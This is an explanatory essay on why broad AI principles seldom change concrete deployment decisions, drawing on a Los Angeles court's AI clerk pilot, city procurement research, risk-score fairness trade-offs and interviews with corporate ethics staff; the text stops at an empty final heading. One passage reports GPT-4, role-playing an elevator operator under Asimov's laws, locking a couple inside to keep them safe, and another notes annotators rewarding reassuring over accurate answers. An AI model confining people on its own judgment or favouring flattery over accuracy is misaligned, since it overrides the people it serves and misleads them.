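# Why high-level AI principles rarely constrain concrete deployment decisions

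## AI principles and the decisions they are meant to govern

An AI principle is a general statement of what an AI system should be or respect, such as fairness or transparency, that does not settle what to do in a given case. Courts, governments and companies have adopted many such principles since about 2016, usually in charters, codes or guidelines. They also make deployment decisions, which are decisions to buy a particular system, switch it on, release it, extend it to new uses or withdraw it. People disagree about whether the principles have much effect on those decisions, and a recent purchase by a court in Los Angeles shows how hard it can be to tell.

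In July 2025 the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, adopted Standard 10.80, a short list of principles for judges who use generative AI (software that produces text or other content on request) while deciding cases. Under the council's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), a judge should take reasonable steps to verify AI material and remove biased content from it, and "should consider whether to disclose" the use of AI in content for the public. Seven months later the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing an AI clerk from the company Learned Hand. The contract is worth roughly $314,000, according to *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, a CalMatters report published by LAist. Six judges and their research attorneys use the tool, mainly to do research, summarize motions and help draft tentative rulings in civil cases.

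The contract also lets the court use the tool on motions to suppress evidence in criminal cases and on motions for relief after a conviction. It allows testing on live cases too, although a spokesperson told CalMatters that staff test only on motions that judges have already decided. When Learned Hand announced the pilot, the court's executive officer, David Slayton, pointed out that Standard 10.80 still applied to the judges. But every line of the standard concerns a judge who already has the tool, not the official who signs the contract, and judges take no part in contract negotiations. Samantha Jessner, the judge who chairs the court's technology committee, learned only recently that the tool might move beyond civil cases. Quite possibly, the court would have bought the same product on the same terms if the standard did not exist.

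### Who adopts principles, and how far they agree

Courts and judicial bodies have written many of these documents. A Council of Europe commission on the efficiency of justice adopted the first European charter on AI in courts in December 2018, and the Council of Europe's *Cyberjustice and AI* page lists many national texts issued since then. The judiciary of the United Kingdom issued guidance in 2023. The councils that oversee the courts of Colombia and Brazil adopted guidelines in December 2024 and March 2025, and France's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, published a charter in December 2025. At the Supreme Court of Ukraine, the head of the court's office instead issued an administrative order on AI use by the office's own employees.

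Google and SAP published their AI principles in 2018. *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022) reports that government agencies had issued more than 50 sets.

Much of what scholars know about the content of this first wave comes from surveys published in 2019 and 2020. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had a document of its own. The survey sorted the contents under eleven headings, none of which appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 73, followed by justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The least common were dignity, in 13, and solidarity, in 6.

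Other surveys found much the same core. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff found privacy and fairness in 17 sets of guidelines each, transparency in 15, and certification of AI products, which an outsider could check, in only 4. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Fjeld, Achten and colleagues sorted 47 principles into eight themes, which they called a "normative core", and noted that interpretations of them differed between documents.

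Among the documents that endorse transparency, Jobin and colleagues found some that call for releasing source code and others that call for disclosing a system's limitations, how it uses data, or investments in AI. Thirteen of the 84 documents do not specify whom they address. Two organizations can therefore both adopt "transparency" and commit to disclosing different things. The surveys compare texts, so they could not show whether either organization had changed what it deploys.

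### Who decides on a deployment

To find out whether a principle affects a deployment, one has to know where the deployment is decided, and that rarely happens in a single moment. In a public body, the decision passes through roughly six steps, usually handled by different people.

| Step | Who usually decides | What they have in front of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need | The department that wants the tool | A statement of needs, often shaped by a vendor's demonstration |
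| Budget | Managers; in some cities the council votes on every contract | The budget and the price |
| Purchase route | Procurement staff, or the department alone for small sums | The procurement handbook and its cost thresholds |
| Contract | Lawyers and procurement specialists, with the vendor | A standard agreement drafted by one side or the other |
| Configuration | IT staff and the vendor | Technical requirements and product settings |
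| Use | The individual employee or judge | A use policy, if there is one |

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) describes these steps in practice, drawing on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities. In a full competitive purchase, the city publishes a request for proposals and a panel of employees scores the replies. One procurement specialist showed the researchers a past IT purchase in which ten evaluators each scored every vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. A principle might affect that result if someone has made it a scorecard criterion or a clause in the contract template. Otherwise, the evaluators may never see it.

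The cities also had to sign a contract before they could access a system behind a vendor's paywall. When harms appeared in use, several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated.

Many purchases also skip most of the steps in the table. Employees can buy AI tools with a government purchasing card without telling anyone, as long as the price is below a limit that varies by city. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5. Departments can also adopt a contract that another government has already negotiated, often without reopening its terms. When vendors add AI features to software a city already uses, there is no purchase to review, and the deployment decision consists of leaving a setting on.

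The Los Angeles tool has an even longer history, because Learned Hand built it on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those companies had made their own decisions, in four steps, before the court decided anything.

The decisions begin with training. Research managers choose what to train and under what security conditions, working from research plans, computing budgets and internal standards. Evaluation staff then test the model for dangerous capabilities, using the company's safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards before release. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the assessment can also draw on outside research, expert advice and monitoring after release. The people who do this work can change while the document stays in place. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, established a dedicated team and an advisory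 group, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. The company has since broken up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*.

Senior executives decide whether to release a model after receiving the evaluation results or a formal risk report. Other bodies may also influence the decision. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of its directors, to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. At OpenAI, a board committee oversees safety, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) describes this committee as "supposedly" able to halt a release. Product and legal staff then write the customer terms,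 which set out what buyers may do with the model. These terms matter most for a company like Learned Hand, and they are probably the main way a model developer's principles could affect how its model is used in a courtroom.

### Principle, policy, requirement and gate

The documents at these steps differ in how specific they are. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum for regulators that runs from principles, such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules, such as a requirement that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they go out of date sooner and encourage box-ticking.

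The same spectrum exists inside organizations. A policy is an organization's instructions to its own people about how to act. A requirement is a pass-or-fail condition that someone can test. A gate is a point in a procedure where a purchase or release cannot go ahead until someone with the power to refuse has approved it.

California has the first two alongside its principles. On the day it adopted Standard 10.80, the Judicial Council of California also adopted rule 10.430, which required any court that did not ban generative AI to adopt a use policy by December 15, 2025. The rule applies to court staff in all their work and to judges except when they are deciding cases. In its policy, the Santa Barbara Superior Court (2025) points out that ordinary software now comes with optional AI features, such as the assistant in Adobe Acrobat.

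The rule has one requirement that anyone could test. If a work for the public consists entirely of AI output, the court must label it and identify the system. Operationalization means turning a principle into something testable, with a consequence for failure. The rule does this about halfway, because it contains no penalty and the word "entirely" excludes most cases. If an employee rewrites one paragraph of an AI draft, the court doesn't have to label it. LAist reports that the policies of the Los Angeles and Riverside courts go no further.

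Another item, which could affect what a court buys, requires courts to forbid staff from entering confidential information into a "public" system, meaning one that lets anyone other than court staff or judges see the data or train on it. A purchasing official could copy that definition into a contract. But the definition might exclude fewer systems than it seems to, because the rule counts contractors as court staff.

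Neither the standard nor the rule gives anyone the job of refusing a purchase, so neither is a gate. Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, did describe one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Google's 2019 external advisory council would have judged projects against the company's AI principles, but Munn points out that its members would have had no power to veto or halt them.

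### When a principle constrains a decision

A principle constrains a deployment decision if the decision would have been different without the principle. The city interviews include examples of three of the five possible outcomes.

- Stopped: a city declined to buy a system because the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary", an answer that city policy did not accept.
- Changed: after a vendor disclosed the limits of its autonomous drones, a city refined its usage policy to keep them out of settings where they were inaccurate.
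- Delayed: OpenAI reports that stricter security standards for its research environments have brought "great cost and delays", though to research rather than to a product release.
- Only relabeled: a company defines "beneficence" to fit product features it has already chosen, a move that Munn warns about.
- Untouched: an employee pays for an AI subscription with a purchasing card, and no reviewer hears of it.

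A deployment is constrained if it is stopped, changed or delayed, but not if it is only relabeled. Even a clear change may have happened for reasons other than AI principles. A city might ground inaccurate drones simply because they are useless to it. Learned Hand (2025) announced that the Michigan Supreme Court bought its platform after a pilot in which users compared the platform's output with the court's own work on past cases. Any careful buyer would make that comparison, even without a charter. Several city employees described abandoning AI purchases because of the price.

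It is even harder for outsiders to tell whether a principle affected a decision. Los Angeles officials would not describe in detail how they will judge whether the tool can safely move into criminal and family cases, and the court refused to say whether plaintiffs know that it is testing the tool on their cases. If the court never extends the tool to criminal motions, the cause could be Standard 10.80, poor test results, or the public objections of the county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, and an observer could not tell which even with a copy of the contract.

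The available records also understate the effect of principles in some ways and overstate it in others. They miss some cases where principles worked, because a purchase that a city turns down leaves no contract for a journalist to find. The refusal over "proprietary" information came to light because an employee described it to researchers under a pseudonym. However, many accounts of safeguards working come from vendors and AI companies, which have an interest in telling them.

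Comparing similar organizations avoids some of these problems. In the city that refused the purchase, an AI review was compulsory and the official in charge could say no. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* reports that in other cities, the people who ran the reviews lacked that power, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. The evidence is suggestive at most, because it covers only seven cities, which the researchers reached through personal contacts, but it compares places where officials applied standards to AI vendors and differed in whether they could enforce them.

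## The view that principles are too vague to decide cases

A simple explanation for the Los Angeles purchase is that a list of principles could not have settled whether to make it. Words like "fair" and "transparent" are so vague that a buyer can sign almost any contract and sincerely claim to respect them. If that is right, the problem arises before budgets or enforcement matter, because even an official who wants to follow a principle cannot work out what it requires.

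### The comparison with medicine

Munn and other critics draw on an argument from Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By 2019, AI ethics documents had converged on principles much like the four of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence and justice. Those four are the core of principlism, an approach in which doctors and ethics committees make general principles specific and balance them case by case. Principlism has shaped medical training and policy for decades, but Mittelstadt thinks the resemblance gives false hope for AI, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

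- Common aims and fiduciary duties. Doctor and patient both want the patient to be well, and the law backs this with a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to put the other person's interests first. AI companies owe that duty to their shareholders, and nobody in AI development has the patient's place.
- Professional history and norms. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847 and has revised it into a highly detailed document, while scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to new research rules. The codes of computing's two largest professional associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and theoretical by comparison.
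- Proven methods for turning principles into practice. Hospital staff rarely reason directly from "beneficence". They work from institutional policies and from precedents in similar cases, with ethics committees for the hard ones. Researchers have developed methods for bringing values into software design, but have tried them mostly in universities.
- Legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the license to practice. A software engineer whom the ACM expels can go on working as before.

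The lack of a common aim and of accountability would matter even if every AI principle were precise, so the argument about vagueness comes mainly from the other two items. Mittelstadt calls fairness and dignity "essentially contested concepts", terms that people define differently because their political and philosophical beliefs differ, not because some of them are mistaken. Everyone can sign a document that endorses fairness because each signatory can interpret the word differently. Their disagreement becomes apparent only when someone has to build or buy something.

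He adds that agreement on a principle does not support the requirements people later derive from it. Going from "fairness" to a norm for lenders, and then to a test for a particular model, takes a new value judgment at each step, and each judgment needs its own justification. This is probably his strongest argument. If 84 organizations endorse fairness, that gives none of them a reason to prefer one statistical test of it over another.

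But the comparison with medicine also suggests that wording is not the only problem. "Do good" is no more precise in a hospital than in a software company, so if doctors can work with such principles and AI developers cannot, the difference must lie largely in the conditions under which the principles are applied. Mittelstadt's remedies fit that reading. He proposes licensing the developers of high-risk systems, setting up binding accountability structures, and studying real products closely enough to build up precedents, but he does not propose redrafting the principles themselves.

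Munn is harsher and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. By "isolated" he means that the industry and university courses around them mostly ignore ethics. By "toothless" he means that breaking them carries no penalty, so he makes a charge of ethics washing, which concerns incentives more than wording. He supports "meaningless" with examples. The Montreal principles call for AI to promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, but the same technology may help people communicate and harm other species through its carbon emissions. "Sustainability" is so vague that the oil and gas industry uses the term to promote its own use of AI.

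Munn concludes that principles do harm because they absorb money and expertise that could go to narrower work such as auditing, documenting datasets and measuring accuracy. He points to research on facial analysis systems that misclassified people because light-skinned faces dominated the data. A dataset balanced by gender and skin type can partly correct that without anyone first defining justice. But someone still had to decide that a system should work about equally well for people of different skin types, which is one reading of fairness, so the narrower work seems to depend on principles more than Munn allows.

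### Three different faults

"Vague" can refer to three problems, which need different fixes. A term may have several meanings. Two principles may conflict, with no rule about which takes priority. Or a principle may have one clear meaning but no threshold for meeting it.

A single principle can use an ambiguous term, set no threshold, and conflict with another principle. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee proposed that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. This is more specific than most principles, and it is about deployment. But an explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a patient, and the proposal doesn't specify how substantial the impact or how full the explanation must be. It also conflicts with the principle of doing good, as *The Role and Limits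 of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) points out. Some algorithms diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but cannot fully explain how, and patients might reasonably want the diagnosis anyway.

A drafter can fix an ambiguous term by defining it and a missing threshold by adding a number. Conflicts between principles are harder to remove by drafting, because each principle may be clear on its own. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, partially solves this by assigning each section a level of authority. When two principles conflict, the one from the higher level takes precedence.

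Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, looked for conflicts that this ranking leaves open. They broke the document into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and had a language model search each group for a situation in which no response could satisfy two rules at once. The search produced 13 candidates, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one, a user submits code that contains a syntax error and asks only for explanatory comments. Two precise rules then conflict, because one requires the model to leave everything else unchanged and the other requires it to produce code that runs.

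Five conflicts is a small number, given that 405 rules make more than 80,000 pairs. The true number may be higher, since the checking model may have missed some. Still, the result suggests that a long document with a priority rule can avoid most outright contradictions. Few AI charters are long, and Mittelstadt notes that there is no universally accepted ranking of ethical principles to adopt.

### What "be fair" requires of a risk score

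COMPAS, software that courts in the United States have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, set off a well-known dispute about fairness. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same share of black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend. Both findings were correct, and a simplified example shows how that can happen.

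Suppose a court uses a tool that rates each defendant high-risk or low-risk, and the defendants fall into two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 50% will reoffend, and in group B, 20% will. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool rates high-risk do reoffend (its precision), and the tool rates 60% of future reoffenders high-risk (its sensitivity). A vendor could cite either the equal precision or the equal sensitivity as evidence that the tool is fair.

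Now consider the people who will not reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of them whom the tool wrongly rates high-risk. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows that the other figures fix this rate:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the group's reoffending rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision, and TPR (true positive rate) is the sensitivity. The formula comes from counting the people in a group of N. Of these, pN will reoffend, and the tool correctly flags TPR × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of false positives is the product of these two quantities. Dividing it by the (1−p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

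For group A, the result is 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40, or 40%. For group B, it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.6 = 0.10, or 10%. Counting the people in each group gives the same results.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, rated high-risk (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| Everyone rated high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk but will not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
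| Everyone who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to get a high-risk rating. Chouldechova also calculates the effect on punishment. If a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, the average gap in punishment between these two sets of people is the penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With a 12-month penalty and a difference of 0.30, the gap is 3.6 months.

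Equalizing the false positive rates would replace one unfairness with another. Suppose the tool had a 40% false positive rate and 60% sensitivity in both groups. In group B it would flag 320 people wrongly and 120 correctly, so only 27% of those with a high-risk rating would reoffend, compared with 60% in group A. The rating would then be weaker evidence of reoffending for members of group B, and a judge would have good reason to give it less weight for them.

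Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes-or-no rating. They consider three proposed conditions for fairness: a given score should correspond to the same actual rate of reoffending in each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who do not. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The proof holds for any way of assigning scores, including a panel of human experts, so a court would face the same problem if it used experts instead of software.

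In the COMPAS dispute, Chouldechova analyzed 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found reoffending rates of 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Because these rates differed, any cutoff that made a high-risk rating equally reliable for both groups had to produce unequal error rates. The two sides also argued over the cutoff. ProPublica counted scores above 4 out of 10 as high-risk, and some critics preferred 7. One could choose a cutoff using the ratio of the harm of a missed reoffender to the harm of a false alarm, but published estimates of that ratio range from 2.6 to more than 15.

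A court that adopts "be fair" as a principle has therefore not said which quantity the tool should equalize, how large a gap it will accept, or where "high-risk" begins. The vendor can decide all three, and will probably choose a test that its product already passes. The principle can still be operationalized, though Munn suspects it may not be possible. A court could require that false positive rates differ by no more than five percentage points. The tool in the example would fail because its gap is 30 points. People would object to this test, as they would to any other, but a purchasing official could apply it.

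### Choosing openly, and shaping a profession

Whittlestone and colleagues accept most of the criticism and argue that AI ethics should instead concentrate on tensions, which are conflicts between values where getting more of one seems to require giving up some of another. Their examples include using personal data to improve public services with some loss of privacy, and using predictions that are more accurate overall but treat some groups worse. Google DeepMind faced the tension between better services and privacy when it worked with the Royal Free Hospital on detecting acute kidney injury early.

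The right response depends on the kind of tension. Some tensions are strict trade-offs, where someone has to choose. Whittlestone and colleagues think public debate should guide that choice because a cost-benefit calculation can hide value judgments. Other tensions exist only because current technology is limited, so an organization can fund research that might ease them or wait before deploying. The risk score involves a strict trade-off as long as prediction is imperfect and the groups reoffend at different rates, so waiting for a better vendor would not remove it.

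This approach improves on a bare list of principles because buyers can learn from it what to ask. A court that knew about the conflict could demand both precision and false positive rates from every vendor. Guidelines can also require developers to choose a fairness measure, apply it and publish the choice. Outsiders could then check the product against that measure. But someone still has to resolve the conflict, and developers who may pick any measure will often pick a convenient one.

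Whittlestone and colleagues also identify a drawback of precision. Some companies' commitment not to develop technology for autonomous weapons is specific enough to hold them to, but it applies to only one sector and many people reject it. Broad principles attract wide agreement partly because they commit their signatories to so little. An organization that makes its principles more precise should therefore expect to lose some support for them.

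Another defense of principlism concedes that principles do not decide cases but holds that they shape the culture of a profession. "Do no harm" does not tell a doctor whether to assist a suicide, but medical schools repeat it because it affects which problems doctors notice and which solutions they consider. Medical culture was once closer to "doctor knows best", and the principle of respect for patient autonomy helped change that. The change matters even where detailed rules exist, because a doctor who does not believe in informed consent may collect the signature without making sure that the patient understands the options.

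If AI developers came to care about fairness in the same way, they might look for unequal error rates before any rule required it. That is plausible, but medicine already had the institutions on Mittelstadt's list, so the medical example cannot show what effect principles would have without them. Even a developer who cares deeply about fairness still has to choose between equal precision and equal false positive rates.

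### Constitutions are vague too

The US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments" without listing any, yet governments lose cases over those words, so vague language can be binding when a court has the authority to decide what it means. Defenders of AI principles might conclude that the principles need someone with the authority to interpret them, and that more precise wording would make little difference.

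Legal scholarship supports part of this view. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) describe how American law keeps vague texts workable. Agencies turn broad statutes into detailed regulations, and federal law overrides conflicting state law. Courts follow earlier rulings and share methods of interpretation, and appeal courts can correct bad readings. In their view, vague wording is acceptable only when institutions like these guard against misreading, and AI companies have almost nothing comparable for the principles they use in training.

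A conversation in which GPT-4 played an elevator operator illustrates the problem. The model was to follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. When told of a virus lockdown, it shut a couple in the elevator to keep them safe. It later let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there risked more harm than good. The law was the same throughout, and nobody was in a position to say which reading of it was correct.

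Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, make a similar point about annotators, the people or models who compare answers so that developers can train a model on the better ones. They draw on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a rule either applies or does not, whereas principles have weights that someone must balance. Annotators balance principles much as judges do. But an annotator who prefers a reassuring answer to an accurate one usually gives no reasons, sets no precedent and faces no appeal, and the trained model may then repeat that preference in millions of conversations.

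The interviews with city employees offer a more direct test because they concern deployment decisions. In several cities, reviewers concluded that AI vendors had failed to meet the city's standards, but many of those purchases went ahead anyway. The standards were clear enough for reviewers to recognize a failure, so vagueness cannot explain why the purchases went ahead. The city that did turn a vendor away had a compulsory review and an official who could refuse, so authority seems to have mattered more than wording in these cases. A contract might give a buyer similar power, even if it contains a phrase as loose as "unbiased AI principles".

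Two experiments by He and colleagues suggest that wording still matters. They took 56 principles from the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, and had five other language models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For a principle about desiring only humanity's benefit, the figure was above 85%.

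The researchers then tried two remedies. In one experiment, they told all five models to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading the principle narrowly. This generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed principles, though some methods worked for one principle and not for another. In the other experiment, they rewrote principles to make them clearer, which also reduced disagreement. Both remedies helped even though no model had the authority to settle the interpretation for the others. But the experiments measured only consistency, and the models could agree on a wrong answer.

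Even detailed wording can leave room for disagreement about cases. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec and asked them to judge whether various responses complied with it. Each pair of judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and the researchers had to settle disagreements by majority vote. The test cases were designed to force hard choices between values, and newer models might agree more often.

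American judges have the authority to interpret a vague criminal law, but they can also strike it down as "void for vagueness" if it gives people too little guidance about what it forbids. People need to know what a law requires before they act. Purchasing officials have the same need, because they sign a contract long before anyone could rule on it. An interpreter can help them only by issuing guidance in advance or by leaving precedents from earlier disputes. The Los Angeles court had neither for its AI clerk, and Standard 10.80 does not make anyone responsible for providing them.

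## The view that principles lose to incentives and authority

Even if Standard 10.80 had spelled out exactly what a fair AI clerk must do and named an official to interpret it, the Los Angeles court might still have bought the same product. People who decide on deployments tend to earn their budgets and promotions through speed, savings or revenue, and the people responsible for the principles usually cannot stop them. If that is the real obstacle, clearer wording would only make violations easier to see.

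### Decoupling

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how many organizations adopt a policy for outside approval and then carry on as before, which they called decoupling. Organizations depend on regulators, customers and other outsiders who expect them to have certain policies and offices. Adopting these makes an organization look legitimate, but following them fully could disrupt the work it exists to do. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school principal who introduces a plan to improve teaching but is rarely in the classroom to see whether anyone follows it.

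This can happen even if the principal and the teachers sincerely believe in the plan. Meyer and Rowan also noticed that decoupled organizations tend to keep their goals "ambiguous and vacuous". This reverses the argument about wording, because an organization that wants to keep its work unchanged has a reason to write vague principles, and to loosen them again if someone makes them precise.

In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling. An organization can ignore its policy, or it can follow the policy but do little to achieve its goal. California's labeling rule for court documents could fail in either way. Court staff might never add the labels, or they might label every document that consists entirely of AI output while the public learns almost nothing, because so few documents are entirely AI-generated.

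Bromley and Powell think that following an ineffective policy has become more common, because outsiders now demand transparency and an organization that ignores its own policy looks dishonest. They expect this most where results are hard to measure, as they are with fairness. A company could therefore complete every fairness review its policy requires and still be decoupled, if the reviews never change a product.

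They also predict that such work will end up in units separate from the main business. Ali and colleagues found a hint of this when they contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

Ethics washing is the accusation that an organization uses ethical commitments to gain reputation or avoid regulation without changing its conduct. The accusation concerns motive, whereas decoupling describes what the organization does. Ben Wagner made an early version of the charge in a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. He proposed ways to tell serious commitments from empty ones, including independent external oversight and a stable list of standards.

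In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti agrees that companies misuse ethics but warns critics against dismissing all ethical work on technology as public relations. She sees moral philosophy as a way to work out which policies are justified, and thinks critics of the industry need it as much as anyone. Someone who calls an ethics board a sham, for example, already relies on a view about what the board owes the public.

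Her warning also matters for interpreting the evidence. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff sometimes get a product changed, though inconsistently. A theory that treats all their work as just for show cannot explain those cases.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, proposes a separate term for companies where ethical review exists but loses influence as competition grows. Deadlines leave less time for review, responsibility is split among legal, product and policy teams, and reviewers can advise but not escalate objections. The distinction is useful because critics can expose a sham review, but a real review team that has lost its influence needs its authority restored. The paper is weak evidence because it compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents, which can hardly show whether competition defeated any particular objection.

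### What ethics staff told researchers

Interviews with the people who do this work get closer to actual decisions. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the sample may leave out some of the most serious disputes.

Hardly anyone described open hostility from product teams, who were friendly and said they wanted to help until the ethics team's advice threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the staff, time and money, and they often consulted the ethics team only after training a model, when changes were expensive. A former engineer said no vice president would defend the team for "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

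Performance targets worked against the staff as well. Companies judged product teams by "North Star" metrics such as revenue or monthly users. One intern's team wanted to slow down parts of a platform to reduce harm, but the burden was on the team to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving them alone. He never saw evidence that strong.

The same intern had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganizations are normal in software companies, but they particularly hurt ethics staff, who had no formal power and relied on personal relationships to get anything done. Speaking up was also risky for them. One man left a company where he had started the ethics work because he expected to become a whistleblower without protection.

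Some of these interviews support the argument about vagueness instead. When ethics staff recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them. A precise requirement would have helped, at least with engineers willing to meet it.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. By then some companies had release procedures with ethics reviews, documentation requirements and shared measurement tools. Staff were far more successful at measuring problems than at getting them fixed. One team built a fairness metric into the platform where its company tests product changes, but engineers were free to ignore the result.

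An applied scientist who joined a high-priority project three months before launch was told that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so a lack of rules or paperwork can't easily explain the remark.

In one dispute over a generative AI product, an ethics team won a partial concession. It wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs. The product team refused because it saw the affected feature as exciting and easy to sell, but it accepted stricter limits in parts of the system with less commercial value.

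Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams were persuaded by three arguments, which were that the law might require a change, that the change would improve the product, or that the company faced a public crisis. Legal risk worked best. One participant said that a single lawyer who called something a regulatory requirement could override any number of unhappy executives. But a legal duty can also lead to paperwork that leaves the product unchanged. A product manager saw "virtually no way" to get the work done when there was no legal risk and a strong trade-off between fairness and product goals. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", a narrow set of improvements that the law or the business already favors.

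The crises provide a rough test of this explanation. During elections or after bad press, ethics staff could make heavier changes than usual. The people and the principles were the same, but the company temporarily had more to lose from harm and gave the staff more control, as one would expect if incentives and authority matter most. But harms are also easier to see in a crisis, which may persuade a product manager without any change in incentives.

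Both studies rely mostly on one side's account, and product managers might say they rejected some advice because the harm was speculative or the proposed fix was poor. Many of the staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed did not want to make the final decision. One was frustrated by the compromises product teams made but thought it right that product managers decide, since a model also has to help its users and be affordable to run. A company may therefore have a defensible reason to give its ethics team no veto, but it then needs some other way to make sure its principles affect decisions.

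*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief based on the same interviews, recommends changing the incentives from outside, through stronger whistleblower protection and regulation that gives leaders a reason to act. It also warns that uniform rules could backfire, for example by forcing every platform to collect demographic data about its users.

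### Whether the teams have gained authority since

Those interviews are more than three years old, and the jobs have changed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. Early studies describe volunteers who tested for bias when they thought of it. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, compulsory checklists, internal audits and oversight committees. Some leading firms require a product to meet set risk thresholds before deployment. At others, good documentation counts toward an employee's performance targets, which gives employees a reason to do it well.

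In one study in the review, Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

However, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Leaders still push back when this work costs money or delays a launch, and teams often have time only for superficial checks. Startups find it even harder to spare the time. The count combines old and new studies, so it can't show whether the situation is improving, but studies from 2024 and 2025 report the same problem.

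Another weakness of the evidence is that interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers know much more about how employees describe their influence than about which products would have been different without them.

Ethics teams have clearly gained jobs, tools and a place in the release process, but there is little evidence that they have gained the power to refuse a release. This looks like the shift Bromley and Powell described, in which organizations go from ignoring their policies to following ones whose effect is uncertain.

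### How Google rewrote a costly principle

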